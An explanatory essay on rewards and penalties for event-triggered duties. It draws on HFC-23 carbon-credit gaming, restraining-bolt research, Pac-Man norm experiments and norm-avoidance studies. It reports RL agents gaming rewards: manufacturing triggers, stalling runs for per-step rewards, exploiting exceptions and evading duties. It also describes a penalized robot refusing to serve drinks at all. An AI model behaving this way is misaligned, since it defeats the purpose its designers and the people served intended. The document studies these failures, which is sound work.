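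The bonus was far larger than the cost of earning it. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, factories could destroy the gas for less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credit prices peaked above €24 in 2008. At that peak, burning one tonne of HFC-23 cost at most about €12,000 and earned credits worth some €280,000. *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* (2010), by the CDM Methodologies Panel, which advised the scheme on its rules, attributed 52% of all credits issued up to then to these projects. It also acknowledged that the credits could be worth more than the refrigerant itself, although taxes in some host countries reduced the profit.

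A factory could earn more credits by making more HCFC-22, which also produced more HFC-23 waste, or by running the process so that each tonne of HCFC-22 produced more HFC-23. Officials saw this risk early, and the CDM's Executive Board asked for a review in September 2004. UNFCCC (2005), a technical paper from the UN climate convention, then examined how the credits would affect the economics of HCFC-22. The crediting rules came to include two caps. A factory could earn credits only on HCFC-22 output up to its highest yearly level in 2000–2004, and only for HFC-23 up to 3% of that output or its own lowest yearly rate in the same period, whichever was lower.

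### What happened under the caps

Many factories produced exactly as much as they could be paid for under the rules. The Methodologies Panel counted twelve plants that stopped production on reaching the output cap, six that went over it and two that stayed below. CDM Watch, a campaign group, reviewed 163 monitoring reports for *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) and described one plant in detail. The plant made 15 to 20 tons of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its cap, then cut back or, in April 2008, shut down. It restarted on 1 May, the first day of the next crediting year.

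Waste rates tracked the crediting rules almost as closely. Before the scheme, they ranged from 1.64% to 5.44% across plants and years. Under it, CDM Watch found that eleven plants ran at or just above the highest rate that earned credits. Another started below its limit, then stayed above it in every later report. Three more moved above and below theirs, and CDM Watch suggested that their operators might not have noticed the incentive or might not have wanted to act on it.

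The strongest evidence comes from two plants that used up their allowance early and then ran for a time without being able to earn credits. Both produced markedly less waste gas per tonne of refrigerant during those periods. At one plant, in China, the rate averaged 1.1% over five months, lower than any rate it had reported for 2002–2004. The Methodologies Panel confirmed that figure and noted that the plant's output was in its usual range, so slower production doesn't explain the drop. Two plants are a small sample, and the panel said that waste rates also depend on the catalyst's age and other operating conditions. But each plant is compared with itself, with and without credits, so a lasting difference in equipment is an unlikely explanation.

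The journal article *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) reached the same conclusions. The plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits, and the crediting rules appeared to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they made. The article and the two earlier documents use data from the same group of registered projects, so their findings are not independent.

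The overall damage is harder to estimate. A plant that made extra refrigerant for the credits may have taken business from another plant, in which case the world's total output rose by less than that plant's. The Methodologies Panel also noted that some plants burned HFC-23 from production above the cap, for which they received no credits. Carbon Pulse reported an economic analysis in which these uncredited cuts may have cancelled out the excess credits. That would mean the scheme did little net harm to the climate, but not that the incentive had no effect, since the same analysis found that some plants had received too many credits after increasing their output in the years that set their caps.

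### What a cap can and cannot do

A cap on the bonus removes the incentive to cause events beyond the cap but leaves it just as strong below. Suppose the household pays the robot for at most three spills a day, and people and pets cause one. The robot can still gain by causing two more. After the third, the bonus gives it no reason to wipe up a fourth, so the designer also needs a penalty. To remove the incentive to cause extra spills, the cap would have to be no higher than the number that would have happened anyway. Even then, a robot that discounts the future might cause spills in the morning to get the money sooner.

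Past records are the obvious source for that number, and the HFC-23 rules used them, but the number can fall. CDM Watch warned that demand for HCFC-22 would drop as countries phased it out under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Factories would then have a reason to keep producing up to a cap based on earlier, higher demand. Credits might also keep an aging factory open or, as the Methodologies Panel noted, discourage its owner from reducing the waste rate during a refurbishment. An owner who skipped that improvement would be failing to prevent extra gas, not deliberately making it.

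In 2013, the CDM's board withdrew two crediting methods for nitrous oxide from nitric acid plants because of similar worries about failing to prevent waste, according to *Has JI reduced GHG emissions?* (2015), a Stockholm Environment Institute working paper. The concern was that operators would put off improvements that were worth making even without the credits.

Joint Implementation, a sister scheme to the CDM for industrialized countries, gave credits to three Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 and another potent gas, sulphur hexafluoride. In 2011 the projects removed the safeguards from their documents and then raised gas production to unprecedented levels, as Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reported. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* described how Lambert Schneider and Anja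 Kollmuss traced the rise in waste gas at the plants. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reported no corresponding rise in the plants' main products, so ordinary business growth doesn't explain the extra waste gas.

The working paper estimates that 66–79% of the credits issued for the periods without safeguards were excess. The timing of the increase in production is strong evidence that the caps had been limiting how much of the gas the plants made, but weaker evidence about anyone's motives. "As researchers we can not prove the fraud," Kollmuss said in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, but she noted that production increased immediately once the plants could gain credits from it.

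### If causing the event is costly or impossible

The condition b > c + m supports the objection that this problem matters only where events are easy to cause. A robot on a bonus alone will respond whenever b is above c, but it will cause the event itself only if b is above c + m. A bonus between c and c + m therefore gets the robot to respond to events without giving it a reason to cause them. If the robot can't cause the event, the bonus has no upper limit.

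People who wanted to revise the HFC-23 crediting method were in effect seeking a payment in this range. Before the Executive Board suspended the method in 2010, CDM Watch requested a revision that would give credits for waste HFC-23 only up to 0.2% of HCFC-22 output. Given the gas's warming effect, that would have cut the most a factory could earn from about 350 credits per tonne of HCFC-22 to about 23. The group calculated that, at credit prices of $10 to $30, the payments would then lower the cost of making HCFC-22 by no more than a third, so nobody would make it for the credits alone. Burning the HFC-23 would still pay, since an incinerator already in place cost less than $0.10 to run per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent.

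The panel's own draft was more generous. According to CDM Watch's (2011) summary, it let the board choose between limits of 1% and 1.4% and based the output cap on average past production instead of the maximum. A later paper, the CDM Methodologies Panel's *Approaches for AM0001*, considered either 1% or a somewhat higher rate, such as 1.2%, for factories that also burned the gas from production lines that earned no credits.

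A low payment could work for HFC-23 because making a tonne of refrigerant costs far more than burning the waste that comes with it. For the robot, causing the event is easier than responding to it. Tipping over a glass lowers its reward by 1 and wiping up lowers it by 4, so the bonus would have to be above 4 to get spills cleaned up and below 5 to avoid encouraging new ones. If the household has both water and oil spills, no single bonus works, because one large enough to get the oil cleaned up also makes it worth tipping over a glass of water.

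The designer also has to use the smallest loss of reward at which the agent could cause the event, which may be well below the loss from the first method that comes to mind. A more capable robot may find a way to lose less, or may only need to be a little less careful.

Whether an event is beyond the agent's control can depend on how the designer describes it. A robot can't make it snow, but if it earns a bonus each time it clears snow from the path, it can push the snow back on and clear it again. A bonus for having the path clear by eight o'clock after each snowfall is much safer, since the robot can earn it only once per snowfall.

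## Paying the agent whenever the rule is satisfied, and why researchers turned to penalties

A bonus that the robot can earn only after a spill gives it a reason to cause spills. The satisfaction encoding removes that reason because it also gives the reward r while the floor stays dry. An early method for training agents to follow rules in temporal logic can reward them this way. When researchers applied it to conditional rules, they found a different flaw: the agent can earn more by taking longer over its work.

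### Restraining bolts

The method is the restraining bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues, named after a device in Star Wars that keeps droids obedient. A bolt is a list of temporal-logic formulas, each with its own reward r. The agent still receives the reward for its ordinary task. At every step, it also receives the reward attached to each formula that its run so far satisfies:

total reward = task reward + sum of r over the formulas that hold

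The designer of a bolt needs to know only the rough size of the agent's task rewards to choose an r that is neither negligible nor overwhelming. One bolt can therefore serve different agents. De Giacomo and colleagues tested this in Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball to knock out bricks. They gave the rule "clear the columns from left to right" to a paddle that could only move and to one that could also shoot. The first learned to follow it in an hour of training and the second in five minutes. Even after training, the method does not guarantee obedience, because a designer can write a rule that the agent cannot follow.

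The rules in these experiments describe goals that the agent reaches once. The software ended the episode as soon as the agent satisfied the rule, so the agent could not keep collecting the reward. However, a conditional rule that begins with "always" already holds at the first step.

### Rules that hold because nothing has happened

In logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. The spill rule therefore holds throughout any run without a spill. Neufeld and colleagues prove more generally in their 2024 paper that as long as the trigger stays false, the rule's automaton stays in an accepting state, where the formula counts as satisfied. A bolt that gives a reward of r for accepting states then gives it at every step.

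In AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), two of the researchers give the example of a rule that cars must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. A self-driving car rewarded whenever this rule holds also earns the reward on every stretch of road with no pedestrians.

Computer scientists call this vacuous satisfaction. It is a known problem in model checking, where a program automatically checks whether a system meets a specification. The usual example is the specification "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which a system satisfies if nobody ever sends a request. In *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, Kupferman and Vardi explain that a successful check can hide a mistake in the specification or in the model of the system. They credit Beer and colleagues with a method for detecting vacuous satisfaction and producing "interesting witnesses", which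 in this example are runs where a request occurs and is then granted.

According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010), Beer and colleagues defined vacuity by whether a formula still holds after part of it is replaced. If the specification holds whatever replaces "followed by a grant", even a statement that is always false, then the grants played no part in the result. Gurfinkel and Chechik call vacuous satisfaction a serious problem in practice because it misleads users into thinking that a system is correct.

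An engineer who learns that a check passed vacuously can disregard the result, but training still adds r to the total that the agent learns to maximize. Avoiding vacuous rewards by rewarding the robot only when there has been a spill and it has wiped it up is the same as using the bonus encoding.

### The merchant that does best by staying put

Neufeld and colleagues use a small version of their merchant game to show the problem with rewarding an agent when it satisfies a rule vacuously. Bandits are attacking the merchant in a dangerous area. The road to the market passes a rock that contains ore and a tree that provides wood. The merchant earns 50 for extracting a resource and another 100 for selling it. It can end the attack by fighting. If it keeps trying to escape instead, its damage reaches the maximum after 15 failed attempts, and it loses 50.

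The rule □(at tree → ¬extract) forbids the merchant to extract wood whenever it is at a tree. This is a conditional prohibition, not a duty to respond to an event. The merchant receives a reward r at every step where it does not break the rule. The paper compares three policies that start from the dangerous area.

| Policy | Task reward | Payment for satisfying the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Obey: fight, then take and sell only the ore | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ | r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) |
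| Disobey: fight, then take and sell ore and wood | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ | r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴ |
| Stall: keep trying to escape | −50γ¹⁵ | r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) |

Obeying and disobeying take equally long, so nearly all of the r terms cancel. The merchant that disobeys gains 50γ⁴ from extracting the wood and 100γ¹⁰ from selling it, and it misses one payment, worth rγ⁴. Obeying is better if rγ⁴ > 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰. Dividing by γ⁴ gives

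r > 50 + 100γ⁶

which at γ = 0.9 is about 103.1.

A merchant that stalls collects r for five more steps than one that obeys, but it never sells anything and eventually loses 50. Obeying is better if

50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵ > r(γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴)

which rearranges to

r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴))

or about 60.0. No payment is both above 103.1 and below 60.0. The totals at three sizes of r show what the merchant does instead.

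| r | Obey | Disobey | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 401 | **436** | 387 |
| 80 | 596 | 612 | **625** |
| 110 | 792 | 787 | **863** |

The merchant does best to take the wood when r is up to about 73.6, and to stall by staying with the bandits when r is higher. At r = 110, obeying is better for the merchant than disobeying, but stalling is still better than either.

A lower discount factor can separate the two bounds. At γ = 0.8, obeying is the best of the three options for any r between about 76 and 123. Neufeld and colleagues reply that a designer may already have tuned the discount factor for the agent's main task and may not be free to change it.

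The merchant could also try to escape once, then fight and carry on as usual. If V is the value of obeying, this delay is worth r + γV, which is more than V whenever r > (1 − γ)V. With γ = 0.9, that is true for any r above about 21.6. A payment of 50 is therefore enough to make the merchant delay, though not enough to make it stall forever.

The bound of 103.1 may also be too high, because it assumes that a merchant that takes wood loses r for that one step only. Unless the designer resets the automaton after the violation, the merchant would lose every later payment too, and any r above about 22.0 would deter it from taking the wood. Values between about 22.0 and 60.0 would then be usable, but if the merchant can dawdle, r must stay below 21.6, so no value meets both limits, though the gap between them is small.

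In experiments with this encoding, Neufeld and colleagues saw the agent prolong its runs and get stuck in cycles. They do not report how often this happened, so their argument relies mostly on the worked example.

### A wage for every step

The satisfaction encoding, which gives the agent r at every step where the rule holds, is equivalent to giving it r at every step and subtracting r whenever the rule is broken. If every run lasts equally long, the constant reward adds the same amount to every policy's total and has no effect on behaviour. But if the agent can influence how long the run lasts, the constant reward gives it an incentive to prolong the run. For example, a cleaning robot whose shift ends when it finishes its chores would gain by doing them slowly, even in a house where nothing ever spills.

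Stalling is a different problem from manufacturing the trigger. A robot that earns a bonus for mopping up spills gains by causing one, whereas under the satisfaction encoding a spill only lowers its reward. The stalling merchant never goes near the tree. It would have the same reason to stall under a rule with no trigger, such as "never carry wood", provided it could obey while standing still. The two problems can overlap if the robot cannot idle, because it could then prolong its shift by causing a spill and mopping it up.

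Causing spills and stalling need different remedies. Capping the number of rewarded cleanups limits what the robot can gain by causing spills, but a stalling robot earns its reward without cleaning anything. Subtracting r at every step would cancel the reward for compliance, leaving only a penalty for violations. A designer could also reward compliance once, at the end of the episode. De Giacomo and colleagues allow for this by including in their formulas a fact called *Done*, which becomes true when the episode is over.

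A single payment at the end of the run for never breaking the rule would have to exceed about 194 to make obeying better for the merchant than taking the wood. The merchant would have no reason to stall, since waiting would only delay the payment. But once it had taken wood, it would have lost the payment and would have no reason to avoid taking more. A single payment at the end of a long run is also harder to learn from, because the agent has to work out which of its many actions mattered.

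### Penalizing violations instead

Neufeld and colleagues reversed the method. In their "normative restraining bolt", each formula describes a violation and carries a negative reward, as in the penalty encoding. They take the idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who proposed in 1958 that "A is obligatory" means that failing to do A necessarily brings a sanction.

With a penalty p for extracting wood, the merchant does better by obeying than by disobeying when p is above 103.1, the same bound as before. Stalling now brings only the loss of 50 at the end, worth about −10.3 at the start, while obeying is worth 75.4. The merchant therefore prefers obeying to stalling however large the penalty is, so a penalty of 110 makes it obey, which no payment for compliance could do.

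The reversed method depends on resetting the automaton, because otherwise the agent would be penalized for a single violation at every later step. Neufeld and colleagues note that their pacifist merchant would then have had no reason to avoid the second dangerous area, since it would have lost points either way. A recurring penalty would also give the agent a reason to end the run early, the opposite of stalling.

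Exceptions to a rule become rewards that offset its penalty. In another version of the game, the merchant loses 100 for extracting wood but gains 100 if it does so while carrying none. It receives the reward only when it also incurs the penalty, so the first piece has no net effect on its score and every further piece lowers it by 100. After training, the merchant extracted wood once. Still, the merchant does better extracting wood when the exception applies than when it doesn't, and an agent that can bring about an exception at will has an opportunity for norm avoidance.

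### Computing how large the penalties must be

The penalties in these experiments came from trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) showed how to calculate them. In multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), the agent keeps a separate score for each goal. In this paper, one score is the task reward, and each norm has its own score, which falls by 1 with each violation. These penalties are discounted like any other reward.

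The designer ranks the norms. The desired policy keeps violations of the top norm as low as possible, then violations of the second norm as low as the first allows, and so on. An algorithm called convex hull value iteration finds every policy that would be optimal under some set of positive penalties. A linear program, a standard method for minimizing a sum subject to constraints, then finds the smallest penalties at which the desired policy beats all the others by a small margin. Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy optimal under these penalties respects the ranking. The proof covers only optimal policies, which training may fail to reach, and it discounts violations, so later ones count for less.

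The calculated penalties are smaller than the hand-picked ones. For the pacifist merchant, penalties of 2.9 for entering danger and 67.7 for failing to unload are enough, instead of 5 and 120. For the ban on extracting wood, 88.1 is enough, instead of 100. When attempts can fail, a smaller penalty also weakens the agent's incentive to keep the duty from arising. But a minimal penalty leaves little room for error. If the price of wood rose after the calculation, breaking the rule might become worthwhile for the merchant.

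A lower-priority norm can carry a larger penalty than a higher-priority one. In one test, the merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to stay out of danger. The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, probably because trading already gives the merchant a reason to go to the market, while the more profitable route passes through the dangerous areas. The merchant crossed the one dangerous area it could not avoid, then went around the next.

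With only the ban on danger in force, the same merchant circled near its home until time ran out. The map had no safe road to the market, so the merchant was doing what the ban required. A penalty does not reward an agent for taking its time, but it can still keep the agent from finishing the task if every way forward involves a violation. For the pacifist test, Neufeld and colleagues set the game to force the merchant towards the market.

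The method takes a lot of time and memory. Calculating the two penalties for the sunset test took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory, even though the test had a small grid and only two norms.

### Pac-Man and the duty to eat a ghost

In their 2026 paper, Neufeld and colleagues switched to a game too large for this calculation. Pac-Man travels through a maze with 55 food pellets, worth 10 points each, and two ghosts that wander at random. It loses 1 point per step, gains 500 for clearing the maze and loses 500 if a ghost catches it. After eating one of two power pellets, it can briefly eat the ghosts for 200 points each.

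The experiments combine four norms into six sets:

- **Vegan:** do not eat ghosts.
- **Permission:** eating the blue ghost is allowed, as an exception to the vegan norm.
- **Hungry:** starting from a score of 0, eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
- **Penalty:** after eating a ghost, stop for one turn.

The hungry norm is an achievement obligation, with time measured by the score. The researchers trained agents with two algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) is the neural-network version of Q-learning, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly in small steps. Each agent received 83 features of the game and the states of the automata.

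To choose the penalties, the researchers ran an automated search with 100 trials for each set of norms, trying values between 50 and 5,000. Their measure lets a large improvement on a lower-priority norm outweigh a slight loss on a higher-priority one. Under a strict ranking, by contrast, a self-driving car whose first priority was to avoid collisions might never leave the garage. For the final results, they trained 20 policies per setting and ran each for 10,000 games.

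| Norms in force | Measure, per game | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hungry violations | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Hungry | Hungry violations | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| None | Vegan violations | 3.71 | 3.64 |
| Vegan | Vegan violations | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Hungry and vegan | Hungry violations | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Hungry and vegan | Vegan violations | 0.09 | 1.03 |

On its own, the hungry norm cut violations by about 81% with DQN and 92% with PPO. The agents still won 82–83% of their games, compared with 84–85% without any norms, and winning requires far more than 100 points, so they were not avoiding violations by losing before reaching that score. The average score fell by less than 60 points. The search had tuned the penalty for PPO, which may explain part of DQN's weaker result.

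When the hungry and vegan norms applied together, PPO reached a sensible compromise, eating about one ghost per game. DQN's violation count makes its performance look much better than it was. It ate a ghost in at most 9% of games and broke the hungry norm in 41%. In the remaining half, it neither fulfilled nor violated the duty because the game ended before the score reached 100. It won only 18% of its games.

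In this case the deadline never arrives, so the formula counts the duty as met. The agent loses 500 points when it is caught, and the search allowed penalties of up to ten times that amount, so an early loss may have lost the agent fewer points than either violation. The agent may also have played badly. The published figures do not show which explanation is right, but a count of violations alone would make the DQN agent look more obedient than it was.

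The delay between neglect and penalty also makes such a duty harder to learn. Neufeld and colleagues trained some DQN agents on images of the game instead of prepared features. With the hungry norm alone, violations fell from 0.71 to 0.14 per game. When the vegan norm applied as well, training failed. The researchers attribute this to the delay, since the agent loses points as soon as it eats a ghost but isn't penalized for failing to eat one until the score reaches 100.

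These results show that penalties can get an agent to fulfil a duty with a deadline. They give little evidence about whether the agent would avoid the trigger, because the hungry duty begins with every game and Pac-Man can't prevent it. The duty to stop for a turn is a better test, since it arises only if Pac-Man eats a ghost. Adding it to the hungry and vegan norms did not make the PPO agent eat fewer ghosts, and the average rose from 1.03 to 1.10 per game. But this is weak evidence, because stopping loses only a point and brings some exposure to the ghosts, the hungry norm requires eating one ghost anyway, and the researchers searched for new penalties when they added the duty. A proper test would need a trigger that the agent is free to avoid and a response burdensome enough to make avoiding it worthwhile.

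## Penalties for failure: keeping the duty from arising

With a penalty of 10 and no bonus, each spill leaves the robot 4 worse off because it has to mop. The robot can therefore gain by trigger avoidance, which means acting so that the duty never arises. The household may be glad if the robot does this by carrying the tray more slowly, but not if it refuses to carry the tray, and the robot avoids the same loss of 4 either way. The best evidence on what to expect comes from landowners in North Carolina who cut their trees early so that a protected woodpecker would not move in.

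### Five ways to owe nothing

The robot can make a spill less likely by pouring less into each glass, putting lids on the children's cups or moving a glass back from the edge of the table.

The robot can also stay away from where spills happen. This helps only if it causes some of the spills itself, or if its duty depends on where it is, for example because it must wipe up only the spills it sees. In the second case, a robot that waits in the hall during breakfast doesn't have to wipe up milk spilled on the kitchen floor.

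If the duty falls on whoever is holding the tray when it tips, the robot can avoid the duty by asking a guest to carry the tray.

A robot whose duties end when it returns to its dock can end the episode early. Suppose housework earns 1 per step, and each step brings a chance s of a spill that is worth −4. Without discounting, one more step is worth 1 − 4s, so the robot gains by quitting when s is above 25%. If the robot fails one attempt in five and each failure carries a penalty of 100, a spill is worth −24 and the threshold falls to about 4%.

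Finally, the robot can cause an exception to apply. If the household excuses it from mopping while its battery is low, the robot can run its battery down before a party.

| What the robot does | Spills in the house | What the household loses |
|---|---|---|
| Carries cups carefully | Fewer | A little time |
| Stays out of the kitchen | Fewer only if the robot would have caused some | Kitchen work and mopping |
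| Hands the tray to a guest | Fewer only if the guest is steadier | The guest's time |
| Ends its shift early | Fewer only if the robot would have caused some | The rest of the day's housework |
| Runs its battery down | About the same | Mopping while the battery is low |

Only careful carrying reliably serves the duty's purpose, but the robot may choose another option if it loses less reward that way.

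### When care gives way to refusal

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 2 for serving drinks for an evening. If it hurries, it has a one-in-four chance of a spill. If it takes care, the chance falls to one in ten, but it earns 0.3 less. If it refuses to serve, it earns no reward but has no risk of a spill.

| Trigger value | Hurry | Take care | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | **1.75** | 1.6 | 0 |
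| −6 | 0.5 | **1.1** | 0 |
| −24 | −4 | −0.7 | **0** |

The robot takes care when the penalty for a spill is between 2 and 17. With a smaller penalty it hurries, and with a larger one the household gets no drinks. The trigger values of −6 and −24 are for a robot that fails one time in five and faces a penalty of 10 or 100, respectively. So a designer who raises the penalty to get more care may get a robot that stops serving.

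The upper limit depends on how much care reduces the chance of a spill. If lids cut the careful robot's chance of a spill to one in a hundred, taking care would be worth about 1.5 even at a trigger value of −24, and the robot would serve drinks again. Refusal can therefore mean that the penalty is too heavy or that the robot has no good way to prevent the event.

### Prevention and evasion

Prevention and evasion can earn the robot the same reward, but they have different effects on the people the duty protects. The duty to mop exists so that nobody slips and the floor doesn't stain. Carrying things carefully serves that purpose because the floor gets wet less often. Refusing to enter the kitchen does not, because other people still spill things there and the robot isn't there to mop.

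A practical test is to count every spill in the house, regardless of who caused it or had to deal with it, and to record how long each one stayed on the floor. The robot is preventing harm if it improves these figures, and evading its duty if it reduces only the number of spills it has to answer for.

Both robots behave as they do because of the penalty, so their motive doesn't help to tell the two apart. Without the penalty, the careful robot would start to hurry, and the robot in the hall would go back into the kitchen.

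This test leaves some cases unclear. A robot that fills every glass only a third full causes fewer spills but makes people wait for their drinks. Whether that is sensible prevention depends on how much service the household would give up for a dry floor, which the mopping rule doesn't specify. Staying out of the kitchen can be prevention during the half hour when the room is crowded and the robot would get in people's way, but evasion for the rest of the evening.

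The test also assumes that the event is bad. A robot that must answer visitors' questions could reduce the number of questions by putting up clear signs or by making itself hard to find, but only the signs give visitors the information they need. For a duty like this, the designer has to measure whether visitors got that information, because a low number of questions is no evidence either way.

### Norm avoidance

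Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) describe norm avoidance, in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, as following the formal rules of a norm while using loopholes to get around its purpose. It differs from disobedience, which Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues define in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* as intentional norm violation.

The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives an everyday example. During the COVID-19 lockdowns more people adopted dogs, partly, it seems, because dog owners were allowed out for walks. People who already had a dog, or wanted one anyway, did nothing wrong by walking it, but those who got one in order to go out followed the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose.

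The thesis also gives a formal definition, which the author calls preliminary. In it, an exception "defeats" a norm, meaning that the norm no longer binds. A step counts as norm avoidance if an exception has defeated the norm, the agent does what the norm would otherwise forbid, and the agent fails to meet these conditions:

- **Outside cause:** something other than the agent brought about the exception, and the agent has no path to its goal that complies with the norm.
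- **Legitimate errand:** the exception arose on a fully compliant path to one of the agent's goals, and no other compliant path would have left the norm in force.

As printed, the thesis counts a step as norm avoidance if either condition fails. Its test cases fit better if a step counts only when both fail. In one case, an obstacle blocks the road, there is no way round, and a self-driving car may mount the pavement. Only the outside-cause condition is met, yet the thesis counts driving on the pavement as correct.

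Two further cases involve an agent that manages a household's electricity. It may buy power from the national grid only if it has taken less than it needs from a pool shared with its neighbours. If the agent takes too little on purpose so that it can buy cheap power and store it, that is norm avoidance. If it takes too little because it is sharing with the neighbours, which is one of its goals, it may buy. In the second case, the agent meets only the legitimate-errand condition. The agent buys the same power under the same exception in both cases, and only the designer's list of goals distinguishes them.

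That list matters in the tram cases too. A tram may break the speed limit only when late. If it waits at a stop to pick up extra passengers and then speeds to make up the time, this is norm avoidance under the thesis's approach, and the tram should have left on time. If serving passengers at a busy stop is itself a goal, the tram may wait there, but it should then shorten its next stop instead of speeding.

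Alcaraz also compares the correct behaviour in all six cases with a policy that maximizes task reward alone. That policy behaved correctly in only one case. In three of the others, it broke the norm because it received no penalty for violations. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how often a penalized agent would resort to norm avoidance.

### The ghost that Pac-Man may eat in self-defence

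The clearest example for a penalized agent is a variant of the vegan Pac-Man game with a different exception to the ban on eating ghosts. Pac-Man may eat an orange ghost to protect itself if the ghost is next to it. Eating ghosts still earns points, so, as Alcaraz points out, Pac-Man gains by moving next to orange ghosts, although the exception was meant only as a last resort.

Suppose a ghost is worth 200 points, as in the version described earlier, and the penalty for eating one without an excuse is p. If p is 50, Pac-Man nets 150 from a forbidden ghost and 200 from a permitted one, so the exception is worth 50. If p is 500, Pac-Man leaves forbidden ghosts alone and nets nothing, so the exception is worth the full 200. In general, the exception is worth p or 200, whichever is smaller. A penalty large enough to stop Pac-Man from eating forbidden ghosts therefore also gives it the strongest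 incentive to seek the exception.

The exception is also too broad. Pac-Man nearly always has to be next to a ghost before eating it, so the permission covers almost every orange ghost it could catch. A condition tied more closely to danger, such as having no other way to escape, would leave a smaller loophole, but Pac-Man could still exploit it by entering dead ends.

Alcaraz bases this example on reasoning about rewards and reports no measurements for it. However, Alcaraz does report seeing norm avoidance in tests of the normative agent described elsewhere in the thesis, and points to another instance in earlier work by Neufeld. Logicians have discussed the problem since the 1990s, but researchers who train agents by reinforcement learning have mostly not noticed it. Alcaraz attributes this to the early stage of their work on norms.

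### From exceptions to triggers

In logic, an exception and a missing trigger are close relatives. With the battery exemption, the duty to mop becomes

□( (spill ∧ ¬low battery) → (wiped R ¬deadline) )

Preventing the spill and running the battery down both make the left-hand side of the rule false, so either keeps the duty from arising. Some of the thesis's exceptions work the same way. Its pavement rule is a ban that applies when the road is not blocked, so a car that blocked the road would both create an exception and switch off the trigger.

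The definition of norm avoidance needs to be changed to fit duties triggered by events, because it applies only when the agent does something the norm would otherwise forbid. If nothing has spilled, leaving the floor unmopped is not such an act. Under this definition, neither the careful robot nor the robot that never leaves its dock is avoiding the norm.

Dropping that requirement would create the opposite problem. Under the outside-cause condition, an agent is suspect when its own actions switched off the norm. If the condition applied to triggers, it would count against the careful robot, because the robot's own care prevented the spill.

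The question about alternatives is more useful. A robot that stays out of the kitchen because it is vacuuming the bedrooms is on an errand the household gave it, whereas one that has work to do in the kitchen and leaves it undone is not. But careful carrying slows the robot down, so it passes this test only if the designer lists a dry floor among the robot's goals. The formula doesn't contain the purpose of the duty, so the designer has to state it separately. Alcaraz reaches a similar limit with exceptions, and doubts that a program could tell them apart from obligations that hold only provisionally unless it had more expert knowledge than the thesis's methods use.

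Agents working together could also get around a definition based on each agent's own responsibility. Alcaraz mentions agents that switch off each other's norms. Two household robots could do this by draining each other's batteries, and neither would have caused its own exemption.

### Controllers that make their own assumptions false

A similar problem arises in controller synthesis, where a program builds a controller from a specification in temporal logic. No controller can cope with every possible environment, so engineers often write the specification as a conditional, which says that the system will do its job if the environment meets certain assumptions. A controller can satisfy that conditional either by doing the job or by making the environment violate the assumptions.

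Suppose a robot has to keep bringing fresh cups into the kitchen, on the assumption that people keep opening the kitchen door. The specification is

□◇(door open) → □◇(cup delivered)

where □◇ means "again and again, without end". A controller that parks the robot against the door makes the left-hand side false. It satisfies the specification without delivering a single cup.

A synthesis program can produce a controller that keeps the duty from arising even without a penalty. The program searches for any controller that satisfies the formula, and blocking the door satisfies it as well as delivering does. For a learning agent, the conditional rule makes this loophole available, and the response cost gives the agent a reason to use it.

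One fix is to also require that the controller never make it impossible for the assumption to come true. This rules out blocking the door, but for the duty to mop it would also forbid putting lids on cups, since lids prevent spills. The formula has the same form in both cases, so it doesn't show that the household wants the door open but doesn't want spills.

### Landowners and the woodpecker

The US Endangered Species Act has imposed this kind of duty on people. It forbids harming an endangered animal, and for decades regulators and courts counted damage to the animal's habitat as harm. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and once a colony had settled on private land, 1985 guidelines required the owner to protect 60 to 300 acres for it. The owner of an identical forest without woodpeckers could cut the trees down freely.

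The birds' arrival was the trigger, and keeping the trees was the response. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) cites estimates that providing for one colony cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber sales. The Act offered no compensation, and each violation could bring a fine of up to $50,000 and a year in prison.

The birds usually nest in pines more than 70 years old, though they sometimes use trees of 40 to 70, and they can travel up to 15 miles to find a new home. An owner could legally keep them away by felling trees before they grew old enough for nesting. In a 1996 guide, the National Association of Home Builders described keeping land unfit for protected species as the surest way to avoid trouble, and noted that people called this the "scorched earth" technique.

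In the model that Lueck and Michael use, an owner fells early if

chance of regulation × income lost to regulation > cost of felling early

The chance of regulation is the chance that the birds arrive and the authorities find them. The robot with the tray makes the same calculation when deciding how much to give up to make a spill less likely.

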